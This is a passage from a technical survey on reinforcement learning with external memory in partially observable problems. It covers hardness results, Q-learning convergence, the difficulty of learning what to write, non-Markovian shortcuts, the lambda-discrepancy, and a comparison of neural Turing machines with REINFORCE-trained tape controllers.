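where ρ(V) measures how much the estimated values vary between agent states. With one common measure of δ, it is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. If γ is 0.9, both errors are 0.01 and the values run from 0 to 10, the bound is 20 × (0.01 + 0.045) = 1.1. Two errors of 1% could therefore cost about a tenth of the best possible total.

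### A clock or a coin in place of a memory

In an MDP, some optimal policy always responds to the same state in the same way. Sinha and Mahajan use two examples to show that this can fail when the agent state is not an information state.

In the first example, the states form an infinite chain numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent one state forward, while the wrong action gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to the start. Action 0 is right in states 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gap growing by one each time, and action 1 is right in all other states. The agent sees only which of two groups its state belongs to. The best fixed deterministic policy repeatedly gets two actions right and the third wrong, for a discounted return of about 4.0 when γ is 0.9. A policy that can change with time can follow the correct sequence and get a return of 10.

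An external memory could serve as the clock. No finite counter can follow the whole sequence by itself, because the gaps keep growing, but six bits are enough to count the first 64 steps. Even if every later action were wrong, the loss would be at most 2 × 0.9⁶⁴ / 0.1, or about 0.024.

The second example has three states and no useful observations. Action 0 gives a reward of −1, 0 or 2, depending on the state, and action 1 always gives −0.5. With γ = 0.9, the best fixed rule is to choose action 1 at random about 39% of the time.

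Both effects arise because the agent forgets. Sinha and Mahajan compare the problem to cooperation among several decision-makers who don't share all their information, since the agent at one moment lacks facts it had earlier. They also prove that randomness doesn't help if the policy can change with time, so it helps only when the agent lacks adequate memory and its policy can't depend on the time.

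### Computing the best policy

If a planner has a complete model of the problem, the difficulty of finding the best policy depends on what the policy can use.

| What the policy can use | Difficulty of finding the best one |
|---|---|
| The true state | Polynomial time |
| The current observation | NP-hard |
| The current observation and a fixed number of memory states | NP-hard |
| The whole history, for a fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete |
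| The whole history, with no end | Undecidable |

Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. Badings, Simão and colleagues report in *Decision-making under uncertainty* (2023) that the problem remains NP-hard when the policy can make random choices.

Adding a fixed memory doesn't remove this difficulty. Meuleau and colleagues derived their hardness result for controllers from Littman's, and *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) gives a simpler reason. A policy with memory can always ignore it, so the hardness results for memoryless policies carry over.

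"Undecidable" means that no program can solve every case exactly, however long it runs. Badings and colleagues note that limiting the policy to a finite memory makes the problem decidable, but the resulting policy may be worse than the best history-based one. Algorithms such as Hansen's can find policies within a chosen distance of the best. If an agent can reach only finitely many beliefs, a planner can list them and solve an ordinary MDP, although the list may be too long to be practical.

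### Will a program learn it?

A learning program usually has no model of its environment. Singh and colleagues proved in 1994 that Q-learning still converges in a POMDP if the program explores with a fixed policy that keeps trying every action. However, its final estimates depend on that policy, unlike in an MDP, where they are the same under any policy that tries every action in every state often enough.

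This can fail badly in the two-state machine. If a program with no memory explores by choosing A 70% of the time, the machine is in state 1 70% of the time, because A always leads there, and A is the wrong action in state 1. On average, A earns −0.4 and B earns 0.4. Q-learning settles on a value of 3.2 for A and 4 for B, so the program always chooses B, which actually earns −9. If it had explored by choosing B 70% of the time, it would have learned to always choose A.

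If the machine's memory automatically records its last action, the memory reveals the state, and Q-learning finds the best policy however the program explores. Suppose instead that the program has one bit of memory and must choose what to write to it. If it explores by choosing both its actions and its writes with a fair coin, the bit carries no information about the state. Every action and every write then has an estimated value of zero, so the estimates don't help the program find the optimal one-bit policy, even though that policy exists. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that a learner that changes its policy in small steps can end up with a worse policy than its memory allows, even if its value estimates are perfect.

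*Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2025) extends the convergence results to Q-learning with regularization, which many practical programs use to discourage overly predictable policies. The paper proves that this form of Q-learning converges to the solution of an artificial MDP. The rewards and transitions of that MDP are averages over the hidden states that the program meets while exploring, so the solution still depends on how the program explores. The resulting policy is usually random, which can help when the agent state leaves out information. A variant cycles through several tables of values, so the program can act differently at different steps of the cycle.

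Other researchers fix the memory in advance as a window on the last few observations and actions, so that the program never has to decide what to write. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, analyse a simple method of this kind. The program acts at random, counts how often each window follows another, and solves an MDP in which the windows are the states. They assume that every state can follow every other with probability at least α, whatever the action, and that every observation has probability at least β in every state. If there are S states and the window covers m observations, limiting the policy to the window adds at most

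4(1 − Sαβ)^(m−1) / (1 − γ)²

to the loss. The amount of data grows with 1/ε², where ε sets the remaining error, so halving that error takes about four times as much data. Earlier results implied 1/ε⁴, or 16 times as much.

The guarantee can still be far from practical. With two states, two actions, α and β both 0.25 and γ at 0.9, the window must cover 46 observations before the bound on the loss drops below 1, where the largest possible loss is 20. The required number of steps also contains the factor (2/0.25)^(2m), which exceeds 10⁸⁰ for that window. A program might need far less in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

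All these window results rely on filter stability, which means that two observers who start with different beliefs come to agree as they see the same data. *Learning POMDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Finite Memory* (2025) proves that a related method converges, and its bound on the final policy again includes a filter-stability term. *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026), which applies the same approach to neural networks, lists two kinds of problem in which differences in belief fade exponentially fast: those where the observations reveal enough about the state, and those where the transitions and observations are random enough.

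The cart's moves and sensor are deterministic, so it meets neither of Jordan and Kamgarpour's assumptions. If it drove back and forth in the middle of the track for longer than the window covers, the window would no longer show whether it was loaded, but a bit written at Load would still be there. The window guarantees cover problems in which old information loses its value, so they leave out many of the problems where a chosen write would help most.

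## Why is it hard to learn what to write?

A program that learns by trial and error starts out neither writing useful notes nor reading them correctly. Either habit is hard to learn because each is useful only with the other, and the reward for doing both may come many steps later.

### Two habits that depend on each other

Suppose a program passes a signpost that is equally likely to point left or right. It writes one bit, and later it has to turn the way the signpost pointed. Let w be the probability that it writes 1 after a left-pointing sign, minus the probability that it writes 1 after a right-pointing one. Let r be the probability that it turns left on reading 1, minus the probability that it turns left on reading 0. The program then turns the correct way with probability

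½ + ½ · w · r

A program that does everything at random has w = 0 and r = 0 and is right half the time. If both numbers reach 1, it is always right. Changing only one of them from zero doesn't affect the success rate, because their product stays at zero. If both rise to 0.1, the program is right 50.5% of the time, but it takes about 10,000 trials for the random error in its measured success rate to shrink to half a percentage point, the size of the improvement.

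Aberdeen and Baxter found the same trap, a zero gradient, in memory controllers. They point out that a single learning step may be enough to escape it, although under slightly stricter conditions the program never learns to use its memory. In the signpost example, a program with r = 0 and w = 0.1 can still learn to read, because reading raises the reward a little, and once it reads, better writing raises the reward too. If both are zero, the program learns neither.

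Young (2019), in *Learning What to Remember*, argues that writing is harder to learn than reading. A program has all its options available when it reads, but it must decide on the spot what to write and cannot later recover what it left out.

Zhang and colleagues encountered the problem with memories made of continuous numbers, which a simulated robot could raise or lower by acting. They tried training with reward alone, using reward-weighted regression, which fits the policy to its own past trials and gives more weight to the successful ones. In a simple navigation task, the program had to travel to a target and then return to where it started, but it learned to do this from only one of four starting points. Reward-weighted regression failed at two harder tasks. In one, a robot arm had to put a peg into one of two holes, but it saw which hole only on the first time step, before it could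 move. In the other, it had to fit plates and bottles through horizontal or vertical slots.

The same kind of memory worked when a teacher chose its contents. For each starting condition, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple controller that received the full state of the simulation and set both the memory and the motors. The network learned to imitate these controllers from its own limited observations, while the controllers adapted to what the network could imitate. This method solved all three tasks, but it requires access to the hidden state during training.

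### Shortcuts to a reward that is not there

A program may learn the right way to use its memory and then stop using it that way. In the recall task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the program gets a reward of 1 only after taking actions a₁, a₂ and a₃ in that order. Suppose the program has learned the best policy, which saves every action, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

| First action, saved to memory | True value | One-step estimate |
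|---|---|---|
| a₁ (right) | γ² = 0.9025 | γ² = 0.9025 |
| a₂ (wrong) | 0 | γ = 0.95 |

The one-step estimate is the immediate reward, here zero, plus γ times the value of the best action at the next memory reading. After a wrong start, the memory contains a₂, just as it does one step before the reward under the good policy. Taking a₃ at that reading has a value of 1, so the estimate for the wrong start is 0.95. The right start leads to a reading that is one step further from the reward, so its estimate is lower.

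Q-learning therefore chooses a₂ and leaves the optimal policy. The reward stops coming, the estimate for a₃ falls, and eventually a₁ has the higher estimate again. Returning to a₁ brings back the reward, which leads to the same mistake. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the learned policy every 10,000 steps and found that it kept switching between the optimal policy and one that earned nothing.

They call these misleading transitions non-Markovian shortcuts. A memory that the program can set freely has more of them than one that can only save actions the program has taken. The best policy in this task needs at least two bits of binary memory. With two bits that it can set freely, the program can pair any of the three first actions with the write that normally means "a₁ and a₂ have happened". If it can only save actions it has taken, only a₂ can mislead it this way as a first action. Q-learning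 was indeed less stable with the two-bit memory.

The cart that clears its bit too early takes a similar shortcut. The incentive to take one is stronger in the gravity domain, a grid with a cookie and a button. The program starts in the bottom left corner and earns 1 for eating the cookie, which ends the episode. An invisible force pulls the program down, so 90% of its attempts to move up move it down instead. At those odds, climbing three rows from the floor takes 1,020 moves on average. Pressing the button turns the force off, and a second press turns it back on.

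One bit is enough to record whether the force is on, but the program can write "off" without going near the button. Its next observation is then one that normally precedes an easy walk to the cookie, so the one-step estimate for the write is high, and the program sets off with the force still pulling it down. With one bit, neither Q-learning nor five-step actor-critic consistently solved the problem. Five-step actor-critic learns a policy and a value estimate together and uses five actual rewards in each update.

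### Longer returns

Value estimates improve when they rely more on observed rewards. In the recall task, a return that runs to the end of the episode gives the wrong start its true value of 0. In the gravity domain, actor-critic did far better with 20-step returns than with five-step ones.

A Monte Carlo estimate averages complete returns and uses no other estimates. For a fixed policy, it converges to the true value even when part of the state is hidden. But each return includes all the randomness in the rest of the episode, so a program needs many of them. SARSA(λ) with λ = 1, which Peshkin and colleagues had found best for the cart, learned to control the single bit in the gravity domain, but its performance was unstable.

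The gap between short and long estimates can also reveal that memory is missing. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland et al., 2024) measures the difference between the action values that a program learns with two settings of λ, such as 0 and 1. This "λ-discrepancy" is 0.95 for the wrong start in the recall task. The paper proves that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP, and that if it is nonzero for any policy in a given problem, it is nonzero for almost all policies.

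This offers a way around the signpost problem, because a program can improve its memory before learning to use it. On several small problems, Allen and colleagues started with a random policy, adjusted the memory to shrink the discrepancy, and only then trained the policy for reward. The resulting policies earned more reward than those without memory.

The discrepancy can be zero even when a task needs memory. In the parity check task, the agent sees two colours in turn, then has to go up if they belong to the same family and down if they do not. Every observation has an average value of zero for every λ, so the discrepancy is zero. Adding one bit of memory with random rules for writing to it nearly always made the discrepancy nonzero.

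For larger tasks, Allen and colleagues trained a recurrent network to reduce the discrepancy while it learned from reward. Over 30 runs, it learned faster and finished with better results on all four tasks than the same kind of network without this extra goal. The tasks included Battleship and a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors. The memory in these tests was inside the network, so the results are only indirect evidence about memory that a program changes by acting.

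### Improvement in small steps

Accurate values still leave the question of how to change the policy. In an MDP, shifting a policy by any amount towards the actions with the highest values makes it better. With hidden state, this is no longer safe. The value of action a at observation o is an average over the hidden states s that the program may be in:

q(o, a) = Σₛ P(s | o) · q(s, a)

The weights P(s | o) depend on the policy, so a large change of policy can invalidate the averages that recommended it.

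In 1995 Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that small changes are still safe. Suppose the program mixes a fraction ε of a new policy into its old one. Its average reward per step changes by

ε · Σ P(o) · J(o) + a remainder of order ε²

The sum runs over observations. P(o) is how often the program receives o under the old policy, and J(o) is how much better the new policy's actions are at o, according to the old values. If the sum is positive and ε is small enough, the first term outweighs the remainder and the reward rises.

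The two-state machine with actions A and B shows how small a policy update may have to be. A program that chooses A 70% of the time earns an average of −0.16 per step, and its action values are higher for B. The table shows the results of mixing in the policy "always B".

| Fraction mixed in (ε) | Change predicted by the first term | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.112 | +0.092 |
| 50% | +0.56 | +0.07 |
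| 100% | +1.12 | −0.84 |

A program that takes repeated small steps climbs to a local maximum, where no small change helps. A large change might still help, but the program has no way of finding it.

### Exact values, enough memory and the wrong policy

Toro Icarte and colleagues built a second recall task to show that a writable memory can lead to such a dead end. The program sees the same observation throughout, takes two actions and then receives a reward.

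| First action | Then 0 | Then 1 | Then 2 | Then 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |

The best sequence is 0 and then 2, which earns a reward of 1. The program starts by choosing every action and every write with equal probability. It then repeatedly shifts its policy by a fixed fraction towards the choices with the highest values, using the exact values for its current policy each time. If several writes are equally good, it picks the one with the highest binary number.

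With one bit, which starts at 0, the initial values are as follows.

| Action | Value when the bit is 0 | Value when the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.46 | −2.38 |
| 3 | −0.48 | 0.56 |

Starting with action 0 looks bad because the program still chooses its second action at random, and taking 0 twice brings a penalty of 5. Action 2 looks bad because taking it after a first action of 2 or 3 brings the same penalty. Action 1 has the highest value when the bit is 0, and action 3 has the highest value when the bit is 1. All writes have the same value because the program acts the same way whatever it reads, so the tie-breaking rule makes it write 1.

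Each shift of the policy leaves the same choices ranked highest, so the program ends up taking action 1 and then action 3, for a reward of 0.75. The proof holds for any number of bits, including five, which is the number given by the formula for a sufficient binary memory for this task. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant can make the loss arbitrarily large.

The proof relies on the uniform start and the tie-breaking rule, so it does not show that every learner would get stuck. But the ties arise because, as with the signpost, what the program writes doesn't affect the values until its actions depend on what it reads.

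### Memories that hold only what happened

Toro Icarte and colleagues' main remedy is to restrict what a program can write. Their Ok memory is a buffer of k past observations. At each step, the program either saves the current observation, which pushes out the oldest one, or leaves the buffer unchanged. An OAk memory works the same way but saves each observation with the program's action. Unlike a fixed window of recent observations, these buffers can keep an item for any length of time.

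An Ok memory gives the program only two memory actions for any k, compared with 2^k for a binary memory of k bits. The program also cannot record an event that has not happened. For example, a cart with an O1 memory can save "Load" only when it is at Load, so its memory cannot indicate that it is loaded before it gets there. The drawback is that an Ok memory can have more possible contents. With ten different observations, an O3 memory has up to 1,331, while a three-bit memory has eight.

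In the gravity domain, O1 clearly outperformed the single bit. In the four-action recall task, a program with an OA1 memory found the best policy because its saved first action showed which second action was right.

True records can still be ambiguous. In another variant of the recall task, the program takes three actions, each either 0 or 1, and the best sequence is 0, 1, 0, for a reward of 3. Any sequence that starts with 1, 0 brings a penalty of 100, and any that starts with 1, 1 brings a penalty of 10. With an OA1 memory, a saved 1 may come from the second step, when action 0 would earn the reward of 3, or from an exploratory first step, when action 0 would bring the penalty of 100. The large penalty dominates the average value of action 0 across these two cases, so even a program with exact values settles on a worse policy.

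A larger memory solves this problem by keeping the two cases apart. Extra memory also tends to remove shortcuts. In the gravity domain, five-step actor-critic did better with O2 and OA2 than with O1 and OA1.

Toro Icarte and colleagues then tried larger tasks with PPO, a widely used method that changes the policy in small steps. They averaged results over 30 runs and compared their memory designs with an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates help it retain information.

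In the two Hallway tasks, the program must find a cookie or collect keys in rooms that it can see only while it is inside them. Programs with O6 or OA6 memories solved both tasks, while the LSTM did no better than acting at random. Two MiniGrid tasks require a program to open doors in order or find a matching object. Programs with O3 or OA3 memories learned good policies in every run, but about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor ones.

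The Hallway comparison tests more than memory, because the programs with external memory used 2,048-step returns and the LSTM used 128-step returns. However, Toro Icarte and colleagues report that these settings suited the LSTM slightly better than the others they tried.

The results on Atari games were more mixed. The programs saw one frame at a time, which hides the direction of movement but little else. O3 beat the LSTM on Seaquest, but on Pong it only matched a fixed window of three frames, which involves no decisions about what to save. OA3 did badly on both games with PPO. With DDQN, a form of Q-learning, it did well on Pong, but the fixed window did best.

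Training was usually faster than with an LSTM, because the program did not have to trace errors back through past steps. The table shows training speeds on ordinary processors relative to the LSTM's, which is set to 1.

| Task | Saved observations (O) | Saved observations and actions (OA) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway, cookie | 9.85 | 8.24 |
| Hallway, keys | 5.37 | 4.32 |
| MiniGrid, doors | 2.18 | 2.48 |
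| MiniGrid, matching object | 2.80 | 2.40 |
| Pong | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| Seaquest | 1.06 | 0.21 |

On Seaquest, OA3 took almost five times as long as the LSTM, which surprised Toro Icarte and colleagues.

### The wait between the write and the reward

A program that can save only true observations may still have to wait a long time to learn whether saving one was useful. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Ma and colleagues, 2023) separates this problem from the problem of remembering. A task's memory length is how far back a program must look to predict rewards and observations as well as it could from the full history. Its credit-assignment length is how many future rewards the program must add up before the best action has a higher total than every worse one.

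They tested the two lengths in a corridor that ends in a T-junction, with a goal in one of the arms. In the passive version, the program sees where the goal is at the start and is penalised immediately for any step that doesn't take it towards the junction. For an episode of T steps, the memory length is T, but the credit-assignment length is 1. In the active version, the program must first take one step away from the junction to find out where the goal is, and the benefit of that step appears only at the end, so both lengths are T.

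Programs with transformers, networks that can look at the whole history at once, solved the passive version with memory lengths of up to 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active version, both failed at 250. Using two or four transformer layers instead of one helped with lengths of around 100, but not with longer ones. The transformers were small, so the exact limits are weak evidence about larger models.

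Ni and colleagues' programs received the history automatically and never had to choose what to keep. If a program in the passive maze had only a writable bit for memory, it would have to record the goal's position on the first step, and a wrong write would not reduce its reward until the last step. The credit-assignment length would rise from 1 to T, so having to choose what to write can turn an easy credit-assignment problem into a hard one without any change to the maze.

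A designer can shorten the wait by rewarding writes directly. Demir (2021), in *Learning What to Memorize*, uses a memory much like Ok and adds a reward for keeping rare observations, on the theory that these are the ones most likely to tell similar places apart. At each step, the program receives

β · [ Σ (1 − P(o)) − c ]

where the sum runs over the observations in memory, P(o) is how often the program encounters o, c is the memory's capacity and β sets the strength of the reward. The result is never positive, so the program cannot profit by delaying the end of the task. With room for one observation and β = 0.1, a stretch of corridor that makes up 90% of what the program sees costs 0.09 per step to keep, and a signpost that makes up 1% costs 0.001. However, a rare but irrelevant observation would look just as attractive as the signpost. Demir relies on the ordinary reward to correct this.

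*Integrating Episodic Memory into a Reinforcement Learning Agent Using Reservoir Sampling* (Young, Sutton and Yang, 2018) describes a program that learns what to store without tracing rewards back step by step. The program stores whole past states. A network gives each new state a weight, and if the memory has room for only one state, the probability that it holds a given state is that state's weight divided by the sum of all the weights so far. When the program recalls a state and then does better than expected, training raises the weight that the network gives to similar states. Training doesn't need the steps in between because the stored state, unlike a single bit, shows what the program saw when it made the write.

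The method is exact only if the program's value estimates are correct. When a memory holds several states, Young and colleagues give credit only to the state the program recalled. This approximation works well only if the program has learned to recall useful states.

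## Should memory be trained by reinforcement or by backpropagation?

A program that learns by trial and error what to write to memory gets only a score for each whole attempt. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, gives more detail by calculating how a small change to each number in the network would change the error. It can do the same for the contents of a memory if a slightly different write leads to a slightly different result. A designer can build a memory with that property, but a web search engine doesn't have it, so a program has to learn to use one some other way.

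### A memory that the gradient can pass through

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a neural network, the controller, to a table of numbers with N slots. A Turing machine, the theoretical computer behind the name, reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. The neural version works on every slot at once. For each read, the controller produces weights w(i) that add up to one, and it receives the weighted average of the slots' contents M(i):

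r = Σ w(i) · M(i)

Suppose three slots hold 2, 5 and 10, and the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The controller reads 0.2 + 4 + 1 = 5.2. If the right value was 5, training can reduce the error by lowering the stored numbers, especially the one in slot 2, which has the largest weight. It can also take weight away from slot 3, whose number is much too high. Backpropagation calculates both corrections, then continues back to the earlier steps that wrote the numbers.

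A write first erases and then adds:

M′(i) = M(i) · [1 − w(i) · e] + w(i) · a

Here e sets how much to erase and a is the new content. With the same weights, and with e = 1 and a = 7, the slots change from 2, 5 and 10 to 2.5, 6.6 and 9.7. The write mostly replaces the content of the second slot, but it also slightly changes the other two.

The controller can find a slot by content or by location. To search by content, it produces a key and gives each slot a weight proportional to e^(β · similarity), where a larger β concentrates the weight on the closest match. To search by location, it shifts its previous weights along the table. An uncertain shift can spread a weight of 1 on one slot into 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 across three, so the controller raises the weights to a power and rescales them. Squaring and rescaling these three gives about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

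Graves and colleagues' diagram of the machine has a dashed line between the machine and the outside world, with the memory on the machine's side. Training treats the memory as part of the network, so writing to it is a step in a calculation and needs no exploration.

In the signpost example, the gradient for the controller's writes is still zero under backpropagation if its output doesn't depend on what it reads. But backpropagation makes this trap easier to escape. When the reading habit r is 0.1, the success rate rises by 0.05 for each unit of improvement in writing. With a soft memory, the program can calculate that slope from one example of each sign instead of estimating it from thousands of noisy trials.

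In the main test, a network received a sequence of random eight-bit vectors and then had to reproduce it from memory. Training used sequences of up to 20 vectors. An LSTM failed soon after that length, while the neural Turing machine copied sequences of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. At length 120, it repeated one vector, so every vector after that came out one place late. Its memory table had 128 slots, and longer sequences wrapped around and overwrote their own beginnings.

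Graves and colleagues plotted the machine's weights to see how it copied. It wrote each vector to the next slot, then returned to the first slot and read them in order, much as a human programmer would. In another task, the machine received a list of items and had to output the one that followed a given item. It learned this almost perfectly within about 30,000 sequences, while the LSTM had not learned it after a million. The machine was worse at counting. When it had to repeat a sequence more than ten times, the most it had seen in training, it did not stop at the right point.

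A successor, the differentiable neural computer, appeared in 2016. According to *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (2018), it also tracked the order of its writes and which slots held something useful. *Neural Attention Memory* (2023) lists finding shortest paths and answering artificially generated questions among the tasks the differentiable neural computer could learn.

### A head that has to move

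*Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) gives a controller discrete tapes. The head on the memory tape moves one cell left, stays where it is or moves one cell right. Because it can't move a fraction of a cell, backpropagation can't calculate how a small change in the move would affect the result. The controller has to learn which moves to make from their consequences, as it would with any other environment.

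Their system still used backpropagation wherever it could.

| Part | What the controller produces | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Input tape, head | Left, stay or right | REINFORCE |
| Memory tape, head | Left, stay or right | REINFORCE |
| Memory tape, content | A vector of real numbers | Backpropagation |
| Output tape, head | Stay or move forward | REINFORCE |
| Output tape, content | Probabilities for the next symbol | Backpropagation |

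The memory is therefore partly environment and partly agent. The agent chooses where to write as an action, but the content it writes is part of the network because error can be backpropagated from a later read to the stored vector.

### Estimating a gradient by trying things

REINFORCE, which Peshkin and colleagues built on, needs no derivative of the tape. It needs only the derivative of the program's own probabilities. The program samples actions, sees what reward follows, and makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. In the version that Zaremba and Sutskever used, the estimate of the gradient is the average over attempts of

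Σₜ ∇ log p(aₜ) · (Rₜ − bₜ)

where p(aₜ) is the probability that the program gave to the action it took at step t, Rₜ is the total reward from that step onward, and bₜ is a baseline, a guess at Rₜ made before the action. The reward was the log-probability that the controller gave to the correct output symbol. Rewards from before step t are left out because the action could not have caused them.

The estimate is right on average but can be very noisy. Suppose a program chooses left or right with probability ½ each, and right earns 10 while left earns 9. If one adjustable number θ sets the odds, the true slope of the expected reward is 0.25. Without a baseline, the estimate is 5 after a move right and −4.5 after a move left. These average 0.25, but the program would need to average about 360 attempts to bring the typical error down to the size of the slope. With a baseline of 9.5, the estimate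 is 0.25 after either move, so one attempt is enough.

Real problems have no such perfect baseline. Zaremba and Sutskever trained a second LSTM to predict future reward, and gave it the whole input first so that it could estimate how hard each example was. They found this and the other ways of reducing noise crucial.

The program also needed a curriculum, because without one it learned only very short sequences, of about five symbols. Training started with short sequences, and the usual length went up by one whenever the error rate fell below 20%, with at least 100 updates between increases. Throughout training, about a tenth of the examples came from the full range of lengths, and removing the hardest ones made the curriculum much less effective.

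Noise made even programming errors hard to detect. Zaremba and Sutskever's early implementations were wrong, which they discovered only after shrinking the problem enough to list every possible sequence of actions and calculate the exact gradient.

### Which tasks the program learned

Zaremba and Sutskever tried an LSTM controller and a "direct access" controller, which had extra connections for copying a symbol straight from the input to the memory or the output.

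| Task | Memory tape available | LSTM | Direct access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | No | Solved | Solved |
| Keep one of every three repeated symbols | No | Solved | Solved |
| Reverse the input | No | Failed | Solved |
| Copy the input two or three times | No | Failed | Solved |
| Reverse it, with the input head moving only forward | Yes | Failed | Solved |

Only the last task required the memory tape, because in the others the program could move back along the input and read it again. The general-purpose controller failed that task. The controller that passed had a built-in mechanism suited to rearranging symbols, which Zaremba and Sutskever call a drawback because the mechanism would not help with many other problems.

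The program did not solve three harder tasks: sorting, adding long numbers, and copying the input several times when the input head could move only forward. It did reasonably well at sorting, but with an improvised method that relied heavily on the LSTM's internal memory. Every task it solved took fewer than 20,000 updates, and training beyond that did not help with the others.

*Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) replaced REINFORCE with Q-learning. The design had a place for a memory, but the experiments didn't use it, so the results concern moving a reading head, not storing information. Q-learning chose the moves, and backpropagation trained the output symbols. This split made the rewards unreliable at first, because a correct move received no reward if the controller had not yet learned which symbol to write.

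Standard Q-learning failed on half the tasks. Three changes helped: dividing the value estimates by the number of symbols still to come, relying on several actual rewards instead of one, and lowering the values of wrong actions. The table shows the share of ten runs that gave perfect answers to all 50 test problems.

| Task | Standard, 100 digits | Improved, 100 digits | Improved, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
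| Copy | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow arrows on a grid | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Add two numbers | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Add three numbers | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiply by one digit | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For reversing and following arrows, these results come from a controller with no internal memory, which can't count steps and so has to look for the marker at the end of the sequence. A recurrent controller never learned to reverse 100 digits. After training on sequences of up to ten, it learned to turn round after ten steps, whether or not it had reached the marker. Recurrent controllers made the same mistake when training showed them the correct moves, so Zaremba and colleagues attribute it to the controller, not to the search for good actions. More internal memory also made copying worse. Standard Q-learning succeeded in 90% of runs with 200 units, 60% with 400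 and 30% with 600.

Results from backpropagation are also a point in favour of keeping memory outside the controller. Graves and colleagues' machine learned the list task faster with a controller that had no memory of its own than with an LSTM controller.

### Quickly or not at all

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (Dietz and Klakow, 2021) trains a program on a task that does need memory. The program reads an unfinished string of several kinds of brackets, such as "[ ( {", and has to close them in the right order. A stack is enough, because each opening bracket can be put on top and taken off when it is closed. The program had a more flexible store, a set of lists that it could add to at either end, and it learned to operate them with REINFORCE. A separate small network learned by ordinary error correction which closing bracket matches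 each opening one.

With random starting weights, the program learned strategies that worked on short strings but failed on long ones. A wrong memory operation, such as removing a bracket from the wrong end of a list, might cause no error until much later, when the program needed that bracket. Dietz and Klakow confirm Zaremba and Sutskever's observation that a program finds the solution either quickly or not at all. They left recurrent networks out of the controller because such a network can come to rely on its internal memory instead of the external one.

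Their remedy was to show the program the correct steps on short strings, stop before it had mastered them, and add noise to its weights. After that, reinforcement was enough to train it. Training then jumped from strings of 10 brackets to strings of 100, which the program learned to handle perfectly with more practice, and then to 1,000, where it was still improving when the experiment ended. Dietz and Klakow found that scores often hid a poor method, so they judged the programs by reading their actions step by step. They give no success rates, which makes the result hard to compare with others.

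Dietz and Klakow describe a 2019 system by Suzgun and colleagues that had already solved the bracket task with backpropagation. It used a soft stack, which adds a bracket and removes one at the same time, then keeps a weighted mixture of the results. After training on strings of up to 50 brackets, without being shown the correct steps, many of the networks handled strings of up to 100 perfectly.

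### What each method costs

Where both methods are possible, backpropagation has worked better. It computes an exact gradient for each example, while REINFORCE has to estimate the gradient by averaging over many attempts. But over long sequences, backpropagated gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow uncontrollably, and Graves and colleagues had to cap them. REINFORCE avoids the false shortcuts that one-step value estimates create in a writable memory, because it learns only from rewards the agent actually received.

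Memory trained by reinforcement takes less computation to use. One soft read of the copying machine's table involves all 128 slots of 20 numbers, or 2,560 numbers. With a million slots, it would involve 20 million. *Learning Efficient Algorithms with Hierarchical Attentive Memory* (2016) points out that this computation grows in proportion to the size of the memory in all designs with standard soft attention. A head on a discrete tape reads the same small number of cells however long the tape is.

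A discrete memory should also cope better with long sequences, since stored symbols don't degrade. The evidence for this is mixed. Zaremba and colleagues' programs generalized from 100 digits to 1,000 on most tasks, a larger increase than the neural Turing machine managed, but they stored nothing. Dietz and Klakow's program did store data, but at first its controller still made small errors that built up over longer strings.

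Discrete contents are also easier to inspect. Dietz and Klakow found most of their program's faults by watching what it did. The soft memory was easy to read in the copying task, where nearly all the weight fell on one slot at a time. But in the list task, Graves and colleagues had to work out that the machine was storing a compressed code for each item and looking the code up later.

The strongest reason to use reinforcement is that many useful stores provide no gradient. Zaremba and Sutskever gave Google's search engine as an example in 2015. It returns results for a query, but no information about how those results would change if the query were slightly different. They could train a model to use a tape with either method, but to train one to use a search engine they would need reinforcement or imitation.

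### Memories that learn while in use

Research on soft memory continues inside language models, which process text as tokens, or pieces of words. Their usual mechanism, attention, keeps an entry for every earlier token, so its cost rises steeply with the length of the text. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, use attention for recent text and store older text in the weights of a small network that goes on learning while the model is in use. For each token, the model produces a key k and a value v, and the memory M learns to return v when given k. Its error is ‖M(k) − v‖², and the update is

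Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) · Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ, with Sₜ = ηₜ · Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ · (gradient of the error)

where α sets how much to forget, θ how strongly to write, and η how much of the previous change to carry over. In the simplest case, M is a single number that starts at 0, k and v are both 1, α and η are 0, and θ is 0.25. The gradient is −2, so M rises to 0.5. If the same pair comes again, the gradient is −1 and M rises to 0.75. Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient "surprise", and the familiar pair causes a smaller write than the new one.

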